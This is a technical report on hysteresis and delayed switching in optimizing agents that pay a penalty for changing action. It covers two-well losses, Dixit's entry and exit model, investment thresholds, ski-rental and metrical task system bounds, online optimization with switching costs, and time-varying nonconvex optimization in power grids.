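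The two solutions also account for the jump differently. In the balanced viscosity solution, the energy dissipated per unit distance is the larger of α and the local slope. At α = 0.5, the jump happens at h = 2.04 and the loss falls by 3.87. The linear penalty for moving 1.73 accounts for only 0.87 of this, and the speed-dependent friction absorbs the other 3.00, even though its coefficient is vanishingly small. For an agent, 3.00 is the net gain available from crossing at this tilt. The agent had been forgoing a smaller but growing net gain since h passed 0.5.

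Energetic solutions still have practical advantages. Mielke and colleagues consider local stability more physically realistic, but they acknowledge that the global formulation needs almost no smoothness assumptions and that researchers have applied it to shape-memory alloys, cracks, damage and superconductors. They also show that local stability is too weak to describe jumps satisfactorily when combined with only an energy inequality, so their definition adds a full energy balance.

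*Modeling solutions with jumps for rate-independent systems on metric spaces* (2008) proves that an energetic solution satisfies the balanced viscosity conditions everywhere except at its jumps. The jumps matter a great deal in the two-well loss because the energetic and balanced viscosity solutions are in different wells between h = 0.5 and h = 2.04.

An observer who sees a late jump in a single upward sweep cannot tell whether it came from global or local search without knowing the loss. *Regularity of weak solutions to rate-independent systems in one-dimension* (2012) proves that any increasing path is an energetic solution of some system with a smooth energy, so the same jump could come from global search on one loss or from local search on another.

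Which solution an artificial agent follows depends on how it searches. An agent that compares all actions at every decision follows the energetic solution under a linear penalty. If it instead takes small steps downhill, it follows the balanced viscosity solution. A strong quadratic penalty makes even an agent that compares all actions jump late, as the earlier calculation showed.

### Entry, exit and the value of waiting

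All the agents so far have been myopic, but hysteresis can also occur without short-sighted errors. The economist Avinash Dixit's 1989 paper *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* shows this with a model of a firm that takes the future into account.

The firm can produce one unit of output per year at a running cost w. Entering the market costs k, and a firm that leaves must pay k again to return. Leaving is free in the numerical example. The market price P moves randomly with a volatility of σ per year and no trend, so the best forecast of any future price is today's price. The firm maximises its expected profit, discounted at a rate ρ. The entry cost acts as a fixed change penalty that applies only when the firm enters.

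If the firm expected today's price to last forever, it would enter when the yearly margin P − w exceeded ρk, the yearly interest on the entry cost, and leave when P fell below w. With w = 1, k = 4 and ρ = 2.5%, the trigger prices are 1.1 for entry and 1 for exit. Between them, the firm keeps its current status, whether in or out of the market, so there is a little hysteresis even without uncertainty.

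With σ = 0.1, the optimal triggers are 1.4667 for entry and 0.7657 for exit. The band between them is about 0.70 wide, seven times the width without uncertainty.

The band widens because waiting has value. A firm that delays entry loses the margin it would have earned, but it learns where the price is going. If the price falls, the firm has saved the entry cost, and if the price rises, it can still enter. Similarly, a firm that is losing money keeps the chance to profit from a recovery without paying k again if it stays in.

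The triggers follow from comparing the value of the firm when it is out of the market with its value when it is in:

- V₀(P) = B·P^2.79 when it is out
- V₁(P) = A·P^−1.79 + 40P − 40 when it is in

The exponents depend only on σ and ρ. The term 40P − 40 is the expected value of producing forever, since a yearly amount of 1 is worth 1/0.025 = 40. The term with A is the additional value of being able to leave, and V₀ is only the value of being able to enter.

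At the entry price, V₁ must exceed V₀ by k, and at the exit price the two must be equal. The slopes of V₀ and V₁ must also match at both prices, because otherwise the firm could do better by moving a trigger slightly. Solving these four equations for A, B and the two triggers gives A ≈ 7.68 and B ≈ 6.36 (calculated for this report, as are the comparisons that follow).

At a price of 1.2, the firm should wait, even though producing forever has an expected value of 8, twice the entry cost k. Entering now is worth 9.5 after paying k, including the option to leave later, while waiting is worth 10.6.

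At a price of 0.9, an active firm loses 0.1 a year, but staying is worth 5.3 and leaving is worth 4.7. The firm stays because re-entering would cost 4, not because of what it originally paid to enter. If re-entry were free, it would leave as soon as the price fell below 1.

Cutting the entry cost narrows the hysteresis band less than proportionally. With k = 0.4, a tenth of the original value, the firm enters at a price 15% above its full cost of 1.01 and leaves at a price 13% below its running cost of 1. The band is then about 0.30 wide, still more than two fifths of its former width. A designer who cuts a fixed charge tenfold may therefore reduce hysteresis by much less than that if conditions are uncertain and the agent looks ahead.

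In this model, foresight reduces hysteresis but does not eliminate it. A myopic firm that set the entry cost of 4 against a single year's margin would enter only at a price of 5 and leave at 1, a band of 4.0. Foresight without uncertainty shrinks the band to 0.1, and adding uncertainty widens it to 0.7.

The firm's hysteresis also persists however slowly prices change. As volatility approaches zero, the trigger prices approach 1.1 and 1, so a gap remains between them.

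Dixit's defence of hysteresis holds only if k is a real expense and not an artificial term in the objective.

### Thresholds in investment models

In Dixit's model, a firm chooses between two states, and an entry cost alone is enough to produce hysteresis. In other economic models, the agent can adjust gradually, and the shape of the objective matters more. The classic example is Skiba's 1978 article on economic growth, in which returns to capital increase early in development and diminish later. A country with little capital therefore gains little from adding more until it has built up a lot.

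In such a model, an optimal plan can lead to either of two stable levels of capital, depending on the starting level. Somewhere between them is a level, called a Skiba threshold, at which the planner is indifferent between building capital up and running it down. Two countries with the same technology and patience that start just on either side of this threshold end up with very different levels of capital.

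A threshold can appear even when returns do not have this shape. Kato and Semmler (2001), in *History Dependence and Hysteresis Effects in an Investment Model with Adjustment Costs*, study a firm whose payoff from its capital stock x is the concave function x − x²/2. The adjustment cost is (c/2)(u/x)², where u is investment, so the same investment costs a small firm much more than a large one. The non-convexity comes from this cost, which is convex in investment and in capital separately but not in the two jointly.

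Capital wears out at a rate δ, and the firm discounts the future at a rate r. At a steady state, investment just replaces the capital that wears out. One steady state is x = 0, and the others satisfy

x(1 − x) = crδ

This equation has two solutions when 4crδ is below 1. The larger solution and zero are both stable. The smaller solution is unstable and lies at or near the threshold.

With c = 1.5, r = 1 and δ = 0.1, the steady states are 0, 0.184 and 0.816. The threshold coincides with the middle steady state, and optimal investment changes smoothly as capital passes through it. With c = 20, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is at 0.105, slightly below the middle steady state of 0.113, and optimal investment jumps there. A firm that starts with capital of 0.10 should let it run down to zero, while one that starts with 0.11 should build up to 0.89. *Tobin's q and Investment in a Model with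 Multiple Steady States* (Kato, Semmler and Ofori, 2007) also reports thresholds and a discontinuous investment rule when adjustment costs depend on size.

Dependence on the starting point becomes hysteresis when a temporary change moves the agent across the threshold. In the example with r = 0.05, suppose c unexpectedly rises above 50. The equation then has no solution, so zero is the only steady state and the firm lets its capital decline. If c returns to 20 while capital is still above 0.105, the firm recovers, but if capital has already fallen below 0.105, the firm continues to run it down even though conditions are the same as before c rose.

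Neither firm in this example is short-sighted or faces uncertainty. Making them more patient, by lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1%, moves the middle steady state from 0.113 to 0.020 and presumably lowers the threshold too, so that fewer starting points lead to zero.

### The direction of a response

An agent with hysteresis may ignore a change in conditions, or respond to it only in part. Whether it could also respond in the wrong direction is a separate question. Dekel and colleagues, whose result on overshooting came up earlier, rule this out under weaker conditions. For an action that is a single number, there are three:

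- The agent starts from an action that was optimal before the change, leaving the penalty aside.
- The change favours higher actions, in the sense that any higher action that was at least as good as a lower one before is still at least as good afterwards.
- No move incurs a smaller penalty than staying put.

At least one optimal response is then no lower than the starting action. In this case, the starting action was at least as good as any lower one before the change, and by the second condition it still is. Moving to a lower action also incurs at least as large a penalty as staying, so a lower action can at best tie with the starting one. When the action has several components, the theorem also requires that they complement each other, so that raising one does not make raising another less attractive.

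The two-well loss satisfies the second condition because raising h lowers the loss more at higher actions than at lower ones. If an agent with global search starts at x = −1 when h = 0, no increase in h will make it move left. This holds for any penalty that is smallest when the agent stays put.

Ruling out overshooting requires the stronger condition given earlier, that longer moves never incur smaller penalties. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails. The optimum shifts from 0 to 2, but upward moves shorter than 3 are impossible and all other moves carry no penalty, so the agent moves to 3 and overshoots. Short upward moves are also impossible in some models of small businesses, because they assume a minimum investment size.

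The KL divergence meets only the weaker of the two conditions. Dekel and colleagues consider an agent that chooses a probability distribution, and they rank one distribution above another if it puts more weight on better outcomes. The KL penalty is smallest when the distribution does not change, as the weaker condition requires, but a longer move in this ordering sometimes incurs a smaller penalty than a shorter one. The theorem about direction therefore covers the KL penalty, but the general theorem about overshooting does not.

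The results extend to a patient agent that adjusts over many periods. If conditions always stay between their old and new values, some optimal path stays between the old optimum and the new one, even if the penalty changes from period to period. This limits how far hysteresis can move an agent. Suppose the agent starts at x = −1 with h = 0, and h rises to 1 and then returns to 0. Depending on its penalty, the agent may finish in either well, but it need never go below −1 or above 1.11, which is the best action at h = 1. If the change is permanent and the penalty stays the same, some optimal path also never reverses direction.

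The condition on the starting point matters because an agent with a change penalty is often not at its optimum when the next change arrives. In the bowl with k = 1 and μ = 3, if the optimum drops from 10 to 0, the agent's action falls from 10 to 5.6 after two decisions. If the optimum then rises to 2, the agent's next action is 4.7, so the action keeps falling even though the optimum has risen.

This exception comes from lag. By contrast, a myopic agent at rest in a trap when h rises either moves up or stays where it is, even if it has spent a long time in the wrong well. This holds at least for losses like the two-well one, in which the tilt multiplies the action. Before the change, no lower action improved the agent's loss by more than the penalty for reaching it. Raising h makes every lower action less attractive relative to the current one and leaves the penalties unchanged, so no lower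 action becomes worth its penalty.

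## Delayed switching: how late an agent moves, and when it never does

The width of a hysteresis loop measures how far conditions must change before an agent moves to the other well. Delay measures how long the move takes. It runs from the moment the other well becomes the better one to the moment the agent crosses into it. (All figures below for the loss f(x) = (x² − 1)² − hx, and for the small worked examples, are original arithmetic.)

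The delay is the time the agent waits in the old well plus the time it takes to travel to the new one. The agent waits until the barrier disappears or the gain from jumping exceeds the penalty. The travel then takes time if the penalty limits the agent's speed. If the new well loses its advantage before the wait ends, the agent never switches.

### Slow drift

Suppose the tilt passes 0 at time 0 and then rises by 0.01 per period. A myopic global searcher with a quadratic penalty leaves the left well at h = μ√(1 − μ/4), as derived earlier, so it waits about 47 periods at μ = 0.5, 87 at μ = 1 and 141 at μ = 2. A local searcher with a quadratic penalty, or no penalty, stays until the left well disappears at h = 1.54, which takes 154 periods. Over that time the right well's per-period advantage grows from 0 to 3.0, and the agent's excess loss totals about 230.

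Halving the drift speed doubles the wait to 308 periods and also doubles the excess loss. In a bowl, halving the speed instead halves the total excess loss over a sweep of fixed length. The agent's distance from the optimum there is proportional to the drift speed v, so its excess loss per period is proportional to v². The sweep takes a time proportional to 1/v, so the total is proportional to v.

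### Creeping past a vanished well

An agent that adjusts continuously, and incurs a penalty at the rate (a/2) × speed², moves according to

a dx/dt = −f′(x) = h + 4x − 4x³

The quadratic decision rule turns into this equation when decisions become very frequent. The agent's speed is the downhill slope divided by a. (Despite the name, inertia a gives the agent no momentum. Where the slope is zero, it stops.)

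When the tilt passes 1.54, the left well disappears, but the slope near x = −0.58 is still almost zero and the agent creeps. Let y be its position relative to −0.58, and let t be the time since the well disappeared, with the tilt rising at rate r. For small y,

a dy/dt ≈ rt + 6.93y²

where 6.93 is 12/√3. Measuring time in units of (a²/(6.93r))^(1/3) and distance in units of (ar)^(1/3)/6.93^(2/3) removes the constants and leaves du/ds = s + u². The solution that has followed the bottom of the well runs off to infinity at s = 2.34, the size of the first zero of the Airy function, a standard function in physics. In the original units, the agent breaks away when the tilt has overshot 1.54 by

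2.34 (ar)^(2/3) / 6.93^(1/3)

With a = 1 and r = 0.01, the overshoot is about 0.057 in tilt, or 5.7 time units. The run to infinity occurs only in the approximation, and the actual agent needs about half a time unit more to get close to the new bottom. The whole delay is therefore about 160 time units, and the agent spends 154 of them waiting for the well to disappear.

Making the drift eight times slower cuts the overshoot in tilt to a quarter but doubles how long the overshoot lasts. Halving the drift rate cuts the overshoot by only 37%, whereas it would halve the lag in a bowl. If a sweep is repeated at lower speeds to separate lag from true hysteresis, the width of a local searcher's loop therefore approaches its limit slowly. The width is 3.19 at r = 0.01, 3.11 at an eighth of that speed and 3.08 in the limit.

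Physicists know this as a scaling law for hysteresis in slowly driven systems. *Dynamic hysteresis at a noisy saddle-node shows power-law scaling but nonuniversal exponent* (2023) traces the two-thirds exponent to an equation of the same form as the agent's, for a cubic system following a steadily rising field. *Memory Effects and Scaling Laws in Slowly Driven Systems* treats a field that rises and falls periodically. The system stays close to a limiting loop made of the two well bottoms and two vertical jumps, at a distance at most proportional to the cube root of the driving rate. In experiments with a semiconductor laser with two stable states, the area of the loop grew with the two-thirds power of the switching frequency.

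According to *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis*, the loop's area stays close to its noise-free value while the noise is below a critical intensity. Above that intensity, the typical area depends mainly on the noise's strength, because random kicks push the system out of its well before the well disappears. So the law is a guide to the delay of a randomly exploring agent only if the exploration is weak.

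### A sudden shift

Conditions can also change all at once. Suppose the tilt flips to H after a long time at −H. At H = 1, the agent starts at x = −1.11, and the right-hand well is now better by about 2 per period.

After a sudden shift to H = 1, a myopic global searcher with μ = 1 moves to −0.88 at its first decision and jumps across to 0.88 at its second. With μ = 2, it moves towards −0.84, the bottom of the left well, and never crosses. The threshold between these outcomes is μ = 1.19. Under the slow drift above, raising μ from 1 to 2 delayed the switch from period 87 to period 141 but did not prevent it.

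As shown earlier, a global searcher under a fixed or linear penalty lands in a trap at every decision, so after a single shift it crosses at once or never. At H = 1 it crosses under the fixed penalty if K is below 2.21, and under the linear penalty if α is below 1. A local searcher stays on the left at H = 1 even without a penalty.

Once H exceeds 1.54, the left well no longer exists after the flip, and every agent with a quadratic penalty crosses eventually. The crossing can still be slow. With a constant tilt, the equation near x = −0.58 becomes

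a dy/dt ≈ (H − 1.54) + 6.93y²

and integrating it over the whole passage gives a travel time of about

πa / √(6.93(H − 1.54))

That is roughly 12a at H = 1.55 and 5a at H = 1.6, using the unrounded threshold of 1.5396. The time doubles when the gap between H and the threshold shrinks to a quarter of its size.

In this range, an observer who watches for only a few time units cannot tell a slow agent from a trapped one. With a = 1 and H = 1.55, the agent slows to a speed of about 0.01 near x = −0.58 but keeps moving. If H is lowered to 1.53, it stops for good at x = −0.61.

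### Keeping a running total

So far, a myopic agent has decided whether to switch by comparing the penalty with the gain from a single period. It does much better if it compares the penalty with what it has already lost by staying.

In this example, the fixed charge for switching is K = 10, and a constant tilt of 0.5 makes the right-hand well better by about 1 per period. An agent that compares one period's gain with K never switches, because 1 is less than 10. Another agent keeps a running total of its excess loss since the right-hand well became better, and switches once the total reaches K. It moves after ten periods, if the advantage still holds. The table compares each agent's excess loss plus any switching charge.

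| Advantage lasts (periods) | One-period comparison | Running total | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 11 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |

The running total never exceeds twice that of the best choice in hindsight, however long the advantage lasts. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10 but doesn't know how many days they will ski.

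Switching after nine periods instead of ten lowers the worst-case ratio to 1.9, and no deterministic rule can do better here. If the agent switches after s periods and the advantage ends one period later, its total loss is s + 10, while the best choice in hindsight would have limited the loss to s + 1 or 10, whichever is smaller. The ratio of these losses is lowest at s = 9. Switching at once has a worst-case ratio of 10, because the agent may lose 10 to avoid a loss of 1. If the agent never switches, the ratio has no upper limit.

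Dixit's firm waits for a different reason. It knows how prices fluctuate and waits to learn where they are going. Using the running total requires no assumptions about the future, but its guarantee covers only the worst case. An agent that knew the advantage would last 100 periods should switch immediately.

The choice of rule also changes the delay under slow drift. With K = 10 and a tilt that rises by 0.01 per period, an agent that uses a running total switches after 32 periods, at h = 0.32. An agent that uses the one-period comparison stays on the left until h reaches about 4.5, after some 450 periods, long after the left well has disappeared.

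The better rule also requires the agent to remember its total and to know, in every period, what it would have lost in the other well. A local searcher does not have this information.

### More than two options

With many options the guarantee weakens, because the agent may switch to an option that turns bad as soon as the agent arrives. Computer scientists study this as a metrical task system, which has a finite set of options, a penalty for moving between any two, and an arbitrary loss on each option in each period. In these systems, every deterministic rule has a worst-case ratio at least proportional to the number of options n. This is the limit mentioned earlier, which Chen and colleagues credit to Borodin, Linial and Saks.

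A simple case shows where the n comes from. Suppose every switch incurs the same penalty K, and in each period an adversary places a small loss ε < K on the agent's current option and none on the others. The agent incurs ε if it stays and K if it leaves, so its losses and penalties add up to at least the total loss the adversary has placed.

A round lasts until every option has received a total loss of at least K. By then the adversary has placed at least nK in losses, and the agent has incurred at least that much. Someone who knew the sequence in advance could have moved at the start of the round to the option that reaches K last, incurring at most K for the move and K in losses. The ratio is at least n/2, so for a loss with ten wells no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below five.

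The adversary has to know where the agent is, and an agent that chooses at random can hide its position. Chen and colleagues also cite a lower bound for randomised rules, which grows much more slowly, like √(log n / log log n).

### Guarantees that survive non-convexity

A guarantee that does not worsen with the number of options needs some restriction on the losses. The restriction can be that every loss, convex or not, rises fast enough with distance from its lowest point.

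Zhang and colleagues consider an agent that ignores the penalty and goes straight to the minimum in every period. They prove that if the penalty is 1 per unit of distance and every loss rises by at least g per unit of distance from its minimum, the agent's worst-case ratio is 2/g, or 1 if g is above 2. The result holds for losses with any number of wells.

Giving the penalty a weight γ in each decision does not improve on this. If γ is below g, the agent makes the same choices as before. If γ is above g, the ratio is unbounded. Suppose the loss is g|x − v| and the agent starts away from v. Each unit of movement toward v lowers the loss by g but adds γ to the weighted penalty, so the agent never moves, and its excess loss accumulates for as long as v stays where it is. The best sequence in hindsight moves once. The one-period comparison therefore fails even when the loss is convex.

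Smooth losses such as the two-well one are too flat at the bottom to meet the steepness condition. For them, Lin, Goel and Wierman (2019), in *Online Optimization with Predictions and Non-convex Losses*, use a more general pair of conditions. With losses shifted so that they are never negative, they require

- f_t(x) ≥ λ[P(x, v_t) + P(v_t, x)] for every action x
- P(x, z) ≤ η[P(x, y) + P(y, z)] for all actions x, y and z

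where v_t is a global minimum of f_t and λ is positive. The growth condition ties the loss at x to the penalty for going from x to v_t and back. If it holds, the best sequence in hindsight cannot stay far from v_t without incurring large losses, so an agent at v_t is never far from that sequence. The other condition is a loose triangle inequality, with η = 1 for linear penalties and η = 2 for quadratic ones. It limits how much an all-knowing planner can save by splitting a long move into short steps.

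Under these conditions, an agent that goes to v_t in every period has a worst-case ratio of at most the larger of 1 + (η + η²)/(2λ) and η². With a quadratic penalty, this bound is the larger of 1 + 3/λ and 4.

In the two-well loss with μ = 1, the largest λ that works is 2(v² − 1), where v is the bottom of the better well. At h = 0.5, λ is 0.24 and the bound is 13.7. A sharper analysis by Zhang and colleagues lowers the bound to 9.5. At h = 0, the wells tie, λ is zero and the bound is infinite. The guarantee therefore lapses around when one well becomes better than the other, which is when the delay begins.

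Ignoring the penalty is a bad policy when the two wells are nearly tied. If h alternates between −0.01 and 0.01, an agent that always moves to the better well incurs a penalty of about 2 per period to avoid a loss of 0.02 every other period.

### Looking ahead

Predictions can bring the ratio close to 1, but only if the agent uses them correctly. Suppose K = 10, switching gains 1 per period, and the agent plans five periods ahead, ignoring everything later. It counts a gain of at most 5, so it stays. At the next decision it makes the same calculation and stays again.

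Synchronized Fixed Horizon Control, an algorithm by Lin and colleagues, uses a constraint to prevent the agent from staying in a worse well indefinitely. It divides time into windows of w periods, where w is the number of losses the agent can see at any time, including the current one. Within each window, it finds the path with the lowest total of losses and penalties among those that end at the global minimum of the window's last loss. The agent therefore returns to the best well at least once per window, whatever the penalty. The plan has w versions, whose windows start at different times. The agent picks one at random at the start and follows it throughout.

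For losses that meet the two conditions, the expected total is at most

1 + (1/w) × max(η/λ, 2(η − 1))

times the best total in hindsight. In the two-well loss with μ = 1 and a tilt that is always at least 0.5 in size, the factor is 1.42 for w = 20 and 1.08 for w = 100. The adversary must fix the sequence of losses before the agent makes its random choice, though Lin and colleagues also give a version that copes with a partly adaptive adversary.

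Lin and colleagues' deterministic version averages the w plans instead of picking one. This works equally well for convex losses, because the loss at an average of several points is never above the average of their losses. With two wells, averaging a plan at −1 with one at 1 puts the agent at 0, near the top of the barrier. Under quadratic penalties, they prove a weaker guarantee for this version, one that does not approach 1 as w grows.

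Predictions do not help with some losses. Lin and colleagues consider losses that are flat over a region and rule out everything outside it. An adversary can repeat each such loss w times, so that an agent looking w periods ahead learns nothing when it has to choose. The repetitions add nothing to the best sequence's total, since it can stay still during them, and the worst-case ratio is as high as without predictions.

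The positive result assumes perfect predictions and an agent that can find the global minimum of a non-convex problem at every step. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) drops both assumptions. A forecaster, such as a machine-learning system, suggests an action in every period, which may be arbitrarily bad. The algorithm alternates between following these suggestions and following a cautious strategy that ignores them. It must switch rarely enough to keep switching costs low, but often enough to avoid getting stuck with whichever is doing badly.

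An agent that trusts a forecaster can do very badly when the suggestions are bad. Suppose losses rise by at least 0.5 per unit of distance, the penalty is 1 per unit, and the agent must come within 10% of the best total when the suggestions are perfect. Rutten and colleagues' lower bound on its worst-case ratio with bad suggestions is then about 3 × 10¹¹. They also prove that a memoryless algorithm cannot benefit from untrusted suggestions, and that under a quadratic penalty no algorithm can combine a worst-case guarantee with a useful gain from good suggestions.

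### Recent results that need convexity

Most recent guarantees still exclude losses with several wells. When the penalty is quadratic, even convex losses are not enough for a guarantee. Senapati and Vaze (2023), in *Online Convex Optimization with Switching Cost and Delayed Gradients*, note that every online algorithm then has an unbounded worst-case ratio, and they assume strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. *Online Convex Optimization with Switching Cost with Only One Single Gradient Evaluation* (2025) makes the same point for deterministic algorithms.

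A planner with foresight can spread a move over time. Suppose an agent starts at 0 and the loss is zero everywhere for T − 1 periods. In period T, the loss becomes extremely steep around either −1 or 1, whichever is farther from the agent. The agent then has to move a distance of at least 1 in a single step and incurs a penalty of about μ/2 or more. A planner who knew the side in advance would have taken T equal steps for a total penalty of μ/(2T), so the ratio of the agent's penalty to the planner's is at least about T.

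In the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, weighing the penalty improves on ignoring it when the losses are convex. Suppose μ = 1 and each loss rises by at least q/2 times the squared distance from its minimum. Ignoring the penalty gives a ratio of 1 + 4/q, with or without convexity. If the losses are convex, giving the penalty a suitable weight lowers the ratio to 1 + 2/√q, which at q = 0.01 is a drop from 401 to 21. Whether weighing the penalty can help without convexity is an open question.

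Other recent work measures regret, the difference between the agent's total and that of some other sequence of actions. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret on every interval at once, even if the penalty strength changes from period to period. Mhaisen and Iosifidis do the same for a fixed charge, measuring regret against any constant action. In both models the agent chooses its action before it sees the period's loss.

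A regret bound that holds on every interval also limits how late an agent can switch. Suppose the regret over any L consecutive periods is at most C√L, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a better action becomes available that lowers the loss by 1 per period. An agent that keeps its old action for L periods accumulates regret L, so L cannot exceed C². With C = 10, the delay is at most 100 periods.

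Mhaisen and Iosifidis also identify a cause of delay that can occur without a second well. The standard algorithm for fixed charges chooses its action from the sum of all past losses. After 1,000 periods that favoured one action, it may take about 1,000 periods of equally strong evidence for another before the sum favours the new action. They prove that the algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to the total time even if the best action changes only once. To address this, they run copies of the algorithm that restart every 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on periods, and shift weight towards the copies that are performing well.

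The methods themselves depend on convexity. The algorithm of Jacobsen and colleagues and several of those by Zhang and colleagues play a weighted average of the actions that their component algorithms propose. With two wells, this average can again land on the barrier. Mhaisen and Iosifidis avoid averaging by drawing one action at random from a mixture of distributions. But to keep the number of switches low, they need an exact formula for the probability density of each action, and their derivation relies on a strongly convex function having a different slope at every point. At h = 0, the two-well loss lacks this property because its slope is zero at three points.

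## When a change penalty helps an agent leave a poor optimum

A change penalty can also free an agent from a poor optimum. In the cases so far, the tilt changed but the wells stayed roughly where they were. If the wells themselves move, an unpenalised local searcher follows the bottom of its well, but a penalised one lags behind and can end up on the other side of the barrier. Two 2019 papers show when this happens: *On the Absence of Spurious Local Trajectories in Time-varying Nonconvex Optimization* (Fattahi, Josz and colleagues) and *Time-variation in online nonconvex optimization enables escaping from spurious local minima* (Ding, Lavaei and Arcak).

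### From repeated decisions to a continuous rule

Both papers start from the penalty on speed described earlier, which is (a/(2τ))(x − xₖ₋₁)² for an agent with inertia a that decides once every τ units of time. At the action the agent chooses, the slope of loss plus penalty is zero:

f′(xₖ, tₖ) + a(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)/τ = 0

The fraction (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)/τ is the agent's average speed over the period. As τ shrinks, the condition turns into the continuous rule already used for slow drift:

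dx/dt = −f′(x, t)/a

Fattahi and colleagues prove that every sequence of such decisions starting from a given local minimum converges to the same solution of this equation. The equation also applies to agents that search globally, because their search becomes local when they make decisions very frequently.

### Two wells that slide back and forth

Ding and colleagues give an example in which the loss keeps its shape but slides left and right, so that f(x, t) = g(x − b sin t). The slope of g is (y + 2)(y + 1)(y − 1), which puts a poor well at y = −2, the top of the barrier at −1 and a better well at 1. The wells slide a distance b to each side, and their top speed is also b.

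Let y = x − b sin t be the agent's position relative to the wells. The continuous rule then becomes

a dy/dt = −(y + 2)(y + 1)(y − 1) − ab cos t

The last term is an extra push of size at most ab. It points right while the wells move left, because the agent lags behind them.

To leave the poor well, the agent has to get past the steepest part of the barrier, where the slope is 0.63, but to be thrown out of the better well it has to get past a slope of 2.11 on the other side. These thresholds and the other calculations for this example are this report's own. The table compares the thresholds with the four runs that Ding and colleagues report, all of which start in the poor well.

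| Inertia a | b | Greatest push ab | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | stays in the poor well |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | escapes to the better well |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | escapes to the better well |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 | tracks neither well |

With b = 5, raising the inertia from 0.1 to 0.3 lets the agent leave the poor well. An unpenalised local searcher would stay in the poor well, where the loss is 2.25 higher than at the bottom of the better one. The penalised agent lags behind the better well after reaching it, but at a = 0.3 the lag never adds more than about 0.3 to its loss.

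The same calculation works for the two-well loss (y² − 1)² − hy if its wells slide in this way. The push then changes the effective tilt, which swings between h − ab and h + ab. An agent can leave the left well only if h + ab exceeds 1.54, and the right well only if ab − h exceeds 1.54. At h = 0.5, an ab between 1.04 and 2.04 can therefore move the agent to the better well but not back. At h = 0, the wells are equally good and there is no such range.

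### How long the push must last

Exceeding the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because the push reaches its full strength only for a moment in each cycle. Approximating both the push and the slope by parabolas near their peaks gives a rough requirement for leaving the poor well:

ab > 0.63 + a√(ab/5.3)

At a = 0.1 the push has to reach about 0.67, and at a = 0.3 about 0.74. A sluggish agent needs a larger margin because it takes longer to cross.

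Fattahi and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for escape that apply to any loss with two wells that slides in this way. The conditions require the push to be at least as strong as the steepest slope on the way out of the poor well, but too weak to carry the agent out of the better one. They also require the push to exceed that steepest slope for enough of the cycle that the surplus carries the agent from the far side of the poor well to a point beyond the barrier.

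Both escaping runs in the table meet these conditions. At a = 0.3 and b = 5, the surplus could carry the agent at least 4.3 units to the right, and the agent needs to travel 2.0 units. At a = 0.1 and b = 10, the figures are 4.3 and 1.7.

Fattahi and colleagues test their conditions on another loss, with wells at −2 and 2. The agent needs a push of at least 2.14 to leave the poor well, and it stays in the better one for pushes up to 4.13. It escapes the poor well in their run with ab = 4 but not in their run with ab = 1.

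They call a path "spurious" if it never permanently settles in the region from which a downhill search, with time frozen, would reach the global minimum. Requiring the agent to stay at the minimum itself would make every path spurious, because inertia makes even an agent that starts there lag behind when the minimum moves.

### Dominant trajectories

Ding and colleagues extend the analysis to losses with many variables, whose wells may change shape as they move. They call the path of a moving local minimum a trajectory. Let m(t) be the trajectory of the better well and e = x − m(t) the agent's position relative to it. In one dimension, the agent then moves downhill in e on the altered loss

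f(e + m(t), t) + a m′(t) e

where m′(t) is the speed of the better well. The added term is a tilt, and its size depends on the inertia and on how fast that well is moving.

The better trajectory is *dominant* over the poor one during some interval if the altered loss leads towards a single resting point near the better well from everywhere in a region that includes the surroundings of both. If U(e) is the slope of the altered loss and ē is the resting point, this means

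U(e)(e − ē) ≥ w(e − ē)²

for some positive w and every e in the region. The slope then points the agent towards ē and is at least w times its distance from ē. In the sliding example with a = 0.3 and b = 5, the better well is dominant for part of each cycle, and the poor well never is.

If the dominance lasts long enough, the agent jumps to the better well. The time required rises with a and falls with w. Another theorem covers what happens afterwards. Suppose the slope within a distance r of the better well's bottom is at least c times the distance from it, and the well moves no faster than v. An agent that starts within r then stays within r if

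a ≤ cr/v

For the sliding example, the best choice of r gives ab ≤ 2.11, so the guarantee holds right up to the threshold at which the agent is thrown out.

These theorems assume that the loss is smooth and bounded below, and that each local minimum exists at all times without merging, splitting or disappearing. The agent must also remain in the region while the better well is dominant. A local searcher in the poor well does not know where the better well is or how it moves, so although the theorems can explain an escape, the agent cannot check their conditions or use them to plan one.

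Ding and colleagues also test the rule on the Ackley function, a standard benchmark with a single global minimum and many shallow local ones. They slide the function back and forth and confine the agent to a moving curve. With a = 0.2, the agent eventually tracked the global minimum in all 1,000 runs from random starting points, after jumping from well to well.

### Evidence from power grids

Grid operators must find the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand within the physical limits of the network. This problem, called optimal power flow, is non-convex, and operators commonly re-solve it by local search every 5 to 15 minutes. *A New Perspective on Optimal Power Flow* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods still often miss the global optimum. Because generators cannot change their output instantly, each solution must stay close to the one before.

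Fattahi and colleagues simulate a test network with nine buses, the points where generators, loads and lines connect. Demand follows California's average daily load for January 2019, and they solve the problem every 15 minutes over 24 hours. They start one path from the global solution and three from poor local solutions. All four paths converge to the global solution, although other local solutions exist at almost every step.

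*Smoothing Property of Load Variation Promotes Finding Global Solutions* (Mulvaney-Kemp, Fattahi and Lavaei, 2021) uses California's load for August 2019 and a 39-bus network that starts with 16 local solutions. The paths from these solutions all merge with the cheapest one within nine hours. The problem still has many local solutions around that time, so the permanent disappearance of the poor solutions does not by itself explain the merging.

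To see how much the load has to vary, Mulvaney-Kemp and colleagues replace the California data with a load that rises and falls in a regular wave. If the load is constant, every path stays where it started. With swings of 5%, four of the 16 paths remain stuck in poor solutions, compared with three at 10% and none at 12%.

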